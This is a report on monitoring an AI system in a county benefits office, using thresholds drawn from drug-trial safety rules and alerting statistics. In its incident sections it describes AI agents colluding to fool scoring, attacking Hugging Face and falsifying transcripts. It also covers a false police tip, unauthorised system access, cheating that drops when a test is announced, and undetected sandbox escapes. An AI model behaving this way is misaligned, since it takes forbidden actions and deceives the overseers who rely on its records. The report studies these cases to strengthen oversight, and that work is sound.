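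The objection also applies to reassuring results. If benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular use, a vendor can't cite an unchanged score to show that its new model is safe for the county's claims. Two models with the same score may fail on different claimants.

The director's written triggers for changes could look like this:

| What the director learns | First step | When to call an outside assessor |
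|---|---|---|
| A public benchmark score has jumped, or a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold | Ask the vendor whether the county's model has changed | Only if the later steps give a reason |
| The vendor plans to install a new model | Rerun the saved claims before the switch | If accuracy falls, many recommendations change, or the vendor won't allow the rerun |
| The system will gain a power to act without a caseworker | Keep the new power switched off | Always, before staff switch it on |
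| Staff have begun a new use | Stop the new use and judge it by its consequences | If the office would have called one before starting that use |
| The saved claims show a change that nobody announced | Ask the vendor for an explanation within five working days | If the vendor can't explain the change, or the errors continue |

The five-day limit is a suggestion. Even if every rerun goes well, the assessor should return after a set period, such as a year, because rerunning the saved claims can only reveal changes in the kinds of case that someone thought to save.

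## Judging unusual outputs and incidents

Faults that the saved claims don't cover may first appear in live work, as an unexplained refusal or a letter nobody remembers sending. The county's director already expects about 40 wrong recommendations a month and can't call an assessor for each one, so the director needs a way to pick out the few that point to an unknown fault.

### Four signs of an unknown fault

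The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what people overseeing an AI system may need to detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A lay overseer can rarely see a strategy, and most mistakes are routine, so looking for four things is more practical.

One reason to call for an outside assessment is an error of a new kind. For example, if a vendor has told a county that its benefits system misreads about one handwritten payslip in 20, another misread payslip is an ordinary error. A refusal that cites a benefit rule the county never had is a new kind of error, even if it costs the claimant less.

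Errors that look ordinary individually can also cluster in one group of people. If Vietnamese speakers file 5% of the claims, about two of the month's 40 errors should be in their claims. If ten are, something about those claims is probably causing the extra errors. Each caseworker may have seen only one of the ten, so the office has to log errors in one place, with enough detail about the claimants to sort the errors by group.

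The county allows the system only to read claims and recommend decisions. If the system does anything else, such as changing an address in the claims database or emailing a claimant's employer, the county doesn't need statistics to judge the incident. The acceptable number of such actions is zero, so one is enough to call for an outside assessment.

The remaining sign is a false or missing report of what the system did. Suppose the system records that it checked a claimant's wages against a state database, but the database has no record of the query. Caseworkers rely on the system's records to check its recommendations, so a false record casts doubt on all the claims they have checked that way, even if the recommendation in this case is right.

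Current models sometimes misreport their work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers used in its code by small but material amounts. The model's account was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automated graders of flagging honest work by mistake.

### The test that drug trials apply to a single event

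People in drug trials fall ill for many reasons, so trial sponsors also must decide which events deserve attention. Under the FDA's safety reporting rule for experimental drugs, a sponsor asks three questions about each bad event.

- **Is it serious?** Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event also counts if a patient may need treatment to prevent one of these.
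- **Is it unexpected?** The sponsor compares the event with the investigator's brochure, which sets out existing knowledge of the drug. An event is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists only something vaguer or milder. If the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.
- **Is there reason to suspect the drug?** The sponsor needs evidence that suggests a causal link, but doesn't need proof. One case of a rare event that drugs typically cause can be enough.

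If all three answers are yes, the sponsor must tell the FDA and the trial's investigators within 15 calendar days of determining that the event qualifies. If the event was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information, so deliberating doesn't extend that deadline.

A single heart attack in an older patient would usually fail the third question, so the rule has a separate provision for pooled data. If an analysis of all the cases shows an event is more frequent among patients who took the drug than in a control group, which can be historical, the sponsor must report that within 15 days of determining that it qualifies. The sponsor must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction that the brochure already lists.

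In a drug trial, the doctors who treat the patients must immediately report every serious event to the sponsor, except outcomes the trial is already counting, even if they think the drug didn't cause it. They include their opinion on the cause, but the sponsor makes the judgment because it can see cases from every hospital.

### Applying the test in the county office

The county can adapt the same questions to its benefits system. An event is serious if someone wrongly loses income, housing or medical care, or if private data reaches the wrong person. The county should also count events that would have done such harm if nobody had caught them, since the software may repeat them on other claims.

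To judge whether an event is unexpected, the director needs a written account of what to expect from the system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes a record that could serve this purpose, in which an assessor lists the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, who has the authority to decide, the data and outside tools that influence results, and anything the review left out. The vendor's list of known failures covers ordinary errors. If the county has neither document, the director should treat every serious event as unexpected.

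A vendor could try to have every incident count as expected by warning that its product "may produce inaccurate results". The drug rule already deals with this, because a vague entry in the brochure doesn't cover a specific event.

The decision record helps determine whether the system contributed to an incident. If a caseworker refused a claim that the system had recommended approving, the system is probably not at fault. If the caseworker followed a wrong recommendation, the system contributed, even though a person made the decision. If the record is missing, the director should assume the system contributed. Caseworkers, like doctors in a clinical trial, should report every serious event and leave the judgment about cause to someone who sees all the reports.

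The director can apply the test to three invented events:

| Event | Serious? | Unexpected? | Reason to suspect the system? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads $1,900 on a handwritten payslip as $7,900, and a family loses a month's benefits | Yes | No, the vendor lists misread payslips | Yes | Repay the family and log the error |
| Several claimants who have only one legal name receive refusals for "incomplete identity" | Yes | Yes | Not from any one refusal, but yes from the pooled cases | Call an outside assessor |
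| The system emails a claimant to ask for bank statements, and its own activity log shows no email | No harm yet, but repeats could expose private data | Yes | Yes, the office's mail server recorded the sender | Remove its access to email and call an outside assessor |

If the system had instead used another claimant's payslip, the error would be unexpected, because the vendor's warning about handwriting doesn't cover mixed-up files. The director should then call an assessor.

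Each of the single-name refusals looks like something a tired caseworker might have done, so the director has a clerk find all the single-name claims. In the six months since the system started, 24 of 60 (40%) ended in refusal, compared with 9 of 60 (15%) in the six months before. This historical control is imperfect because the county may have changed its identity rules or received different applicants. But the director only needs a reason to suspect the system before calling an assessor, and this gap is large enough to be one. The assessor can then investigate the other explanations.

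The email should worry the director most, because the system did something the county had not allowed and its log did not record it. A strict reading of the drug rule would still let the county ignore the email, since it caused no harm.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generated example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July, the model submitted an invented tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The tip reported a sighting of "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

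It is hard to say whether Anthropic's Claude model exceeded its permissions when it sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, sign in to or register on a site, give personal details, or send anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." An overseer should list what a system may do and treat everything else as forbidden, because nobody can foresee every bad action.

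A clearer sign was that the tip was false. Anyone who compared it with the page could have noticed this, but nobody did. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on 28 September.

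Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A 15-day reporting deadline counted from the day of discovery would not have helped, because Anthropic would have met it. An overseer also needs a rule for how often someone reads what the system has sent out, such as a weekly sample of its letters and form entries.

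The spam filter prevented any harm, so the tip would not count as serious if judged only by the harm it caused. But a false witness statement could have led detectives to an innocent person, so the tip meets all three conditions if potential harm counts.

While gathering records to share with METR, an outside assessor, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that search, which covered about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The AI agent that Anthropic used for the search overlooked a set of records. Staff noticed the omission in August, before METR had read anything, and then found a fourth case, from January. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as severe.

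Detection can be much faster if a monitor checks for the right thing. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

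The intrusion into Hugging Face was far larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

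Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which shows two of the four signs clearly. The agents acted far outside their assigned tasks, and some recognised this in their written reasoning. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. An overseer with only those transcripts would have had a mostly accurate account with some false entries.

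The investigators first arrived on 29 July, 18 days after the attack began. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it. They spent six days on site in total, and METR published its findings on 26 August. An assessor who points out missing data may be given more of it, so the county should ask for interim findings as well as a final report.

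The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. That was too much for three people to read, and METR says it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues note that the team also could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly.

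OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

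METR also admits that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A county that pays its own assessor avoids most of this problem, because the assessor doesn't need another invitation from the vendor.

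The investigation covered only what the agents did and why. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover more, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a shorter investigation can establish the basic facts first. The same order would suit the county. An assessor could first find out how many emails the system sent and to whom, which might take days, and then look for the cause.

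### What people without training notice

Users sometimes find faults that developers miss, although neither of these cases came to light through an ordinary user's complaint. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they posted their own test pictures. Twitter had checked for bias before release and found none. It took further analysis by the company's researchers to confirm the fault and measure its size. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra's *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people.

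Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein call this kind of discovery "everyday algorithm auditing" in a 2021 paper of that name. They argue that formal audits miss some harms that appear only when people use a system in their daily lives. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos and colleagues watched people search for harmful behaviour in algorithms and found that people's own experiences of bias guided where they looked and what they recognised. If nobody in the benefits office has a single legal name, the staff may not notice anything odd about those refusals. The claimants would notice at once, but each of them knows about only one case.

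People who receive automated advice all day are less reliable at spotting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

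Caseworkers could be better or worse than radiologists at catching wrong recommendations. The office can measure this by giving them 50 closed claims as an exercise, with wrong recommendations on ten, and counting how many of those ten they overrule. If they catch four, the director knows that a low number of overrulings in live work is poor evidence that the system is accurate.

Complaints and appeals deserve more weight than their number alone would justify, because the people who make them have a strong reason to check the result closely. The office should log the reason for each one as well as the outcome. But hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment, so the office has to check some approved claims itself to find errors in claimants' favour.

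### If the system suspects a test

All this assumes that a system behaves much the same whether or not anyone is checking, which recent evidence gives good reason to doubt. AI researchers call a system's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". A system with this ability could behave well only during tests, pass an assessment and then cause harm in use.

peralice ran a small experiment on this. Claude Fable 5.2 received a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one artificial task. Still, an assessor who saw only the runs with the extra line would have missed about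 four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating.

Developers more often measure whether a model suspects it is being tested than how that suspicion changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a reading of the model's internal activity linked its suspicion that it was being tested to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A customer therefore can't tell from the 43% figure how much to discount a good test result.

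*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK institute AISI on 2 December, covers the related problem of monitoring systems in use. Developers commonly monitor one AI model with another, which reads the first model's actions and written reasoning. The technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

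*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers some of the results. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can't check work that a model does without writing it down. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes any good behaviour in those runs harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

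The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. In 100 runs, that means 36 attempts and about 16 undetected escapes. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards and was following instructions to escape, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a benefits office. They show that an absence of alarms is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong than it was a year ago.

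Test awareness makes little difference to most of the county's faults, though. A system that can't read a handwritten seven will misread it in both tests and live work. New kinds of error and clusters of errors are therefore still good signals, especially when they come from real claims. Test awareness mainly threatens the evidence about forbidden actions and false reports, because a system could hold back from these while it suspects it is being watched.

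Bad behaviour during a test is also good evidence, even if the system seems to have believed that nothing was real. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task during one of AISI's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. If the vendor dismisses a forbidden action in a trial run because "the system knew it was a trial", the director should still call an assessor.

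Records that the AI system can't alter are also reliable evidence. Rein points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs, but recommends treating an AI agent's own transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and treating the software that records them as a critical security system that needs protection. The county's mail server, payments database and access logs can serve as independent records if the AI system has no permission to edit them. A clerk can compare them with the system's activity log once a week, and any mismatch counts as a false or missing report.

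Disguising a test is less dependable. The office can mix its saved claims into the normal queue to make them look like live work, but in earlier research AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use. A clean result on the saved claims is therefore better evidence of the system's accuracy than of what it would do if it had a chance to break a rule.

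Instead of staging a test, the county can check real claims after they are decided. Each month a clerk draws 50 decided claims at random, and an experienced caseworker decides them again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Because the clerk draws the claims after the system has processed them, the system can't treat the checked claims differently from the rest. If the possibility of a check led it to handle every claim carefully, claimants would be no worse off. At half an hour a claim, the check takes 25 hours a month, and the office can start with fewer claims if it can't spare the time.

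## Setting thresholds with numbers

After six months of the monthly check, an experienced caseworker in the county office has decided 300 claims a second time. The director needs to know how strong a conclusion 300 claims can support, and how many errors should trigger a call to an outside assessor. The arithmetic requires only a calculator, but someone with statistical training should check the thresholds before the county writes them into its plan.

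For these counts, a serious error is a decision that follows a wrong recommendation and leaves a claimant without money the county owes them. Serious errors should be much rarer than the 40 or so wrong recommendations a month, because caseworkers catch many of those and others change a payment by only a few dollars.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the 300 claims contain no serious error. If *r* is the true share of all claims that have one, the chance that 300 claims drawn at random are all free of serious error is (1 − *r*)^300. When *r* is 1%, that is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A system with a rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the director can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three. After *n* clean cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural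 logarithm of 5% is about −3.

This 1% limit still allows 40 serious errors a month in the county's claims. Lowering it to 0.2% would take 1,500 clean claims, or 30 months of checking. Clean tests are good evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests of AI models. To keep the chance of passing a harmful model below 5%, a tester needs 299 clean results if the harm occurs once in 100 tests, and 29,956 if it occurs once in 10,000.

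The limit isn't an estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that using the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect can make it look more common than it is. The clerk can also calculate limits for subgroups, but they are much higher because the samples are smaller. If Vietnamese speakers file 5% of claims, about 15 of the 300 sampled claims are theirs. The rule is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives a limit of 18%. Because that many of their claims could contain a serious error even though the sample is clean, the clerk should draw extra claims from small groups.

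A count of zero also depends on how thorough the search was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking this before concluding anything from the count. If the second caseworker recognises only 80% of serious errors, the 300 claims count as 240, and the limit rises to 1.25%.

Errors that occur together also make the sample less informative. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar those cases are, usually from 0 to 1. If the clerk took the claims in batches of ten from single caseworkers, and *ρ* was 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9, so the 300 claims would count as about 158 and the limit would be 1.9%. Drawing claims at random from the whole office avoids most of this loss. The rule doesn't work for the 200 saved claims, because the office picked them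 by hand.

### Testing the vendor's promise

Suppose the vendor's contract limits serious errors to 0.2% of claims, or eight a month. A sample of 300 claims should then contain at most 0.6 serious errors on average. The table shows the chance of finding more.

| Serious errors in 300 claims | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% |

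One error is no reason to doubt the vendor. Three would be a reasonable threshold for a single check, because a system that kept the promise would produce three or more errors in only about 2.3% of such samples, or one in 43. The chance that the vendor kept its promise is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely a fault was before anyone looked. Three errors in 300 give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just over 0.2% to about 2.9%.

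### Looking more than once

The director won't want to wait six months, but every extra look at the results is another chance for a false alarm. If a system with no real problem has a 5% chance of failing each of five tests on separate data, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. In a clinical trial, the figure for five looks is lower, about 14%, because each look includes the earlier patients. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulated false alarm rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four.

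Trial statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each look, to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial near 5%. The table gives the three best-known sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks. The committee considers stopping when the trial's *p*-value falls below the threshold for that look.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
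| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 (final) | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop a trial early, but it requires a strict final test. O'Brien and Fleming's is almost impossible to cross at the first look, and its final threshold is close to the usual 5%. Haybittle and Peto's is the simplest, because its early thresholds are so strict that researchers can leave the final one unchanged.

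Early results are unstable, so trials require strong evidence to stop early. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two equally good treatments in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. With 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29, and the difference had a *p*-value of 4.2%. Anyone using the ordinary 5% threshold could have stopped the trial and announced a benefit that didn't exist. By the end of the simulated trial, the gap was still 16 patients, but its *p*-value was 21%.

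Stopping for benefit is also hard to undo, because the trial stops enrolling patients and doctors may start using the treatment. A stroke trial in Brazil stopped after a quarter of its planned patients had completed follow-up, because the *p*-value was 0.4%, below the stopping boundary of 1.25%. When the researchers included everyone already enrolled, the estimated benefit hardly changed.

### Whether safety alarms should be as strict

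Clinical trials generally require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001), an early draft of its advice on monitoring committees, called it usually appropriate to demand "less rigorous proof of harm" than of benefit before stopping a trial. The agency kept this position in its 2024 draft, according to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*.

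The trial protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs uses Pocock's boundary for serious side effects and one like O'Brien and Fleming's for benefit. At the first look, a safety result must be 2.37 standard errors from no difference, which would happen by chance in the harmful direction about 0.9% of the time. A benefit must be 4.33 standard errors away, which would happen by chance less than 0.001% of the time. By the third look, the two thresholds are the same.

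The FDA notes, however, that a committee may need firmer evidence of harm if a drug already seems to help, because stopping would deprive patients of the benefit. A county could use the same argument against switching off a system that gets payments to people faster. The argument is weak against calling an assessor, because claimants can still get their payments during the assessment. The threshold for calling an assessor should therefore be lower than the threshold for switching off the system.

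The county should also treat its thresholds as more binding than a trial committee does. Ciolino and colleagues regard stopping boundaries as guidelines that the committee weighs along with everything else it knows. That makes sense for a panel of doctors and statisticians, but not for a lay director.

### A score that allows for any number of looks

The boundaries in the table are designed for trials that end, but a benefits system may run for years with no planned final look. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way of monitoring AI products, which is to repeat a 5% significance test on recent scores whenever a new score arrives. This method raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

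Li uses a method that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The county can run a simple version on its monthly sample. The director starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 for each serious error, and multiplies it by 0.992 for each reviewed claim without one. The multipliers come from comparing a faulty system, with errors in 1% of claims, to one that meets the promised rate of 0.2%. An error is five times as likely from the faulty system (1% ÷ 0.2%), and a clean claim is slightly less likely (99% ÷ 99.8%).

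If the vendor keeps its promise, the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score will ever reach 10 to one in 10, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 to one in 20, no matter how often the director checks. If the director checks 50 claims each month, the rule fits in a short table.

| Serious errors so far | Call if the score must reach 20 | Call if the score must reach 10 |
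|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | Within the first 100 claims |
| 3 | Within the first 200 | Within the first 300 |
| 4 | Within the first 400 | Within the first 500 |
| 5 | Within the first 600 | Within the first 700 |

Three errors in 300 claims bring the score to about 11, which is enough to trigger the looser rule but not the stricter one. The looser rule suits a safety alarm better. If the true error rate is 1%, the looser rule has about a 60% chance of firing within six months and an 80% chance within a year. It is still slow because 50 claims a month is a small sample.

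A change in the reviewer can look like a change in the system. Li studied AI products that are graded by another AI model, where an update to the grader can make scores fall even when the product is working well. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of human-graded items and having the current grader score them regularly. The product can't affect those scores, so a shift in them points to the grader. This method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs in which its version had silently changed. The county can do the same by adding ten old claims with agreed answers to each month's pile. If a new reviewer starts finding errors in those claims, the reviewer is stricter, and the office doesn't yet have evidence that the system has become worse.

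The monthly rerun of the saved claims has the same problem with repeated looks. Twelve separate tests at 5% would give a sound system a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing 5% by 12 gives a safe threshold of about 0.4% for each rerun, but the drop from 190 correct claims to 178 would then not count, because its exact *p*-value is 2.3%. The county can keep the 5% threshold because crossing it only obliges the director to ask the vendor for an explanation, which takes little effort.

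### How fast errors use up an allowance

A monthly sample could take too long to reveal that a bad update has made the system start refusing dozens of valid claims. To catch the problem sooner, the director has to count the serious errors that appear in complaints, appeals and caseworkers' reports.

Software engineers judge such counts by how fast they use up an allowance. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error allowance. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed rate. A service with a constant burn rate of 1 uses its whole allowance in exactly 30 days, and one with a burn rate of 2 uses it in 15 days.

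Google suggests alerting the engineer on duty when a service uses 2% of its allowance in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so at a burn rate of 1 the service would use 1/720 of the allowance in an hour. Using 2% in an hour takes a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. With an allowed error rate of 0.1%, that means 1.44% of requests are failing. In general, the burn rate is the share of the allowance used, times the length of the whole period, divided by the length of the window.

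| Share of allowance spent | Window | Burn rate | Google's suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4 | Alert an engineer at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6 | Alert an engineer at once |
| 10% | 3 days | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1 | Deal with it the next working day |

A single window would miss some slower burns. If the only alert fired at a burn rate of 36 over one hour, a service burning at 35 would never set it off, although it would use up its allowance in 20.5 hours. Google also recommends checking a second window one-twelfth as long, so that an alert stops soon after the errors do.

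The county can copy this method but not the numbers. Its allowance is eight serious errors a month, and 2% of that is 0.16 errors, so a single error would set off the one-hour alarm. Google describes the same problem with low-traffic services. At ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the month's allowance.

One of Google's remedies is to measure over a longer window. At the promised rate, the county should see about 1.9 serious errors a week. Four in a week is a burn rate of 2.1, but chance alone would produce that in 12% of weeks, or about six times a year. Six in a week is a burn rate of 3.2 and would occur by chance only about once in 19 months, so six is a better threshold. Claimants don't report every error, so when six are known, the actual number is probably higher. The office should also date each error by when the complaint arrived, because an appeal can take weeks to decide.

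Google also combines related services, and counties that use the same product could combine their error counts. Ten similar counties would together expect about 19 serious errors a week, and that number would hardly ever double by chance. A fault that affects only one county's rules could go unnoticed in the total, so each county should also keep its own count.

### When a call is worth its cost

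These thresholds limit false alarms, but they don't settle whether an alarm is worth paying someone to investigate. The director should escalate when

*p* × *b* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault, *b* is the chance that an assessment would find the fault and get it fixed in time, *L* is the loss if nobody fixes it in time, and *C* is the cost of the assessment. The left side is the loss that the county can expect an assessment to prevent.

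Suppose a fault would raise the rate of serious errors from 0.2% to 1%. That adds 32 errors a month, or about 400 in a little over a year. At $5,000 each, *L* is $2 million. If *b* is 0.6 and an assessment costs $40,000 (an invented price), the director should call for one when *p* is more than 3.3%, which is 40,000 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000,000).

If the system passed an outside assessment before it started, an adviser might put *p* at 2%. Another assessment would then prevent an expected loss of $24,000, which is less than the assessment costs. For a system that nobody has tested, *p* might be 10% and the expected loss prevented $120,000, so it would be worth calling for an assessment before any alarm.

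Over a year, a trigger set at a running score of 10 catches about 80% of faulty systems (its sensitivity) and fires for at most 10% of sound ones. If 1,000 counties each had such a system and 2% of the systems were faulty, the year would look like this:

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious fault | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

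Of the 114 alarms, 16 are genuine, so an alarm raises *p* from 2% to 14% (the positive predictive value). About six alarms in seven are false, but the call is still worth making, because 14% × 0.6 × $2 million is about $168,000, four times the cost. Staff may start to ignore alarms that are usually false, so the director should explain this arithmetic to them beforehand. If the trigger doesn't fire, *p* falls to about 0.5%.

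The director can also work out how many false alarms the county can afford. Let *d* be the trigger's sensitivity and *f* the highest false alarm rate at which calling still pays:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*b* × *L* − *C*)/*C*

With the county's figures, this is 0.0204 × 0.8 × 29, or 47%. Calling on every alarm would be worthwhile even if almost half of the systems without faults set one off during the year. But this limit applies to a full year, so a monthly false alarm rate has to be converted first. A trigger with a 10% false alarm rate each month has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, which is too high even if the trigger catches every fault.

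In other settings the tolerable rate of false alarms is tiny. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar formula for simulated robots that stop and start again when a monitor predicts failure. Even for a detector that caught every failure, the tolerable rate was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, because stopping a failing run saved little time and a needless stop meant a whole new attempt. The monitors received favourable verdicts on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 cases, but acting on their alarms did not prove better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. The director therefore can't decide whether to act on a built-in monitor's alarms just from a vendor's claim that the monitor is accurate.

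### Combining signals

Several weak signals can justify a call when none of them would alone. They are easier to combine using odds, which are *p* divided by 1 − *p*. A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears with a faulty system divided by how often it appears with a sound one. For the running score's trigger, that ratio is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. The new odds are 8 to 49, the same 14% as before.

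Suppose the vendor has also refused twice to share test results. In the earlier example with 100 vendors, 12 of the 30 with faulty products refused twice, as did 4 of the 70 with sound ones, so two refusals are 7 times as likely from a vendor with a faulty product. If the two signals are independent, the odds that the product is faulty become 56 to 49, and *p* is 53%.

Reassuring evidence works the same way, with a ratio below 1. The running score is itself a likelihood ratio, and after 300 clean claims it is about 0.09. Even with one serious error in 300 claims, the score is about 0.45, which still lowers the suspicion of a fault, because a system with a 1% error rate would usually have produced about three. Kaur finds the same effect in AI safety tests. The effect applies only to errors that the county expects at some rate, so a single forbidden action still calls for an assessor.

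Multiplying two signals' separate likelihood ratios is wrong when the signals have the same cause. Appeals and complaints often rise together because the same unhappy claimants make both. If each has a likelihood ratio of 8, treating them as independent raises *p* from 2% to 57%. But suppose that once appeals have risen, complaints also rise 90% of the time with a faulty system and 70% of the time with a sound one. The complaints then have a ratio of only 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, and *p* rises to 17%. The director should ask what a new signal adds to the ones already counted.

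Few offices have the data to measure such overlaps. A cautious alternative is to group signals by source, such as claimants, the monthly review, the vendor and the mail server's records, and count only the strongest in each group. Google's alerts have a similar problem, since one severe failure can cross three thresholds at once and trigger three notifications unless someone suppresses the extra ones.

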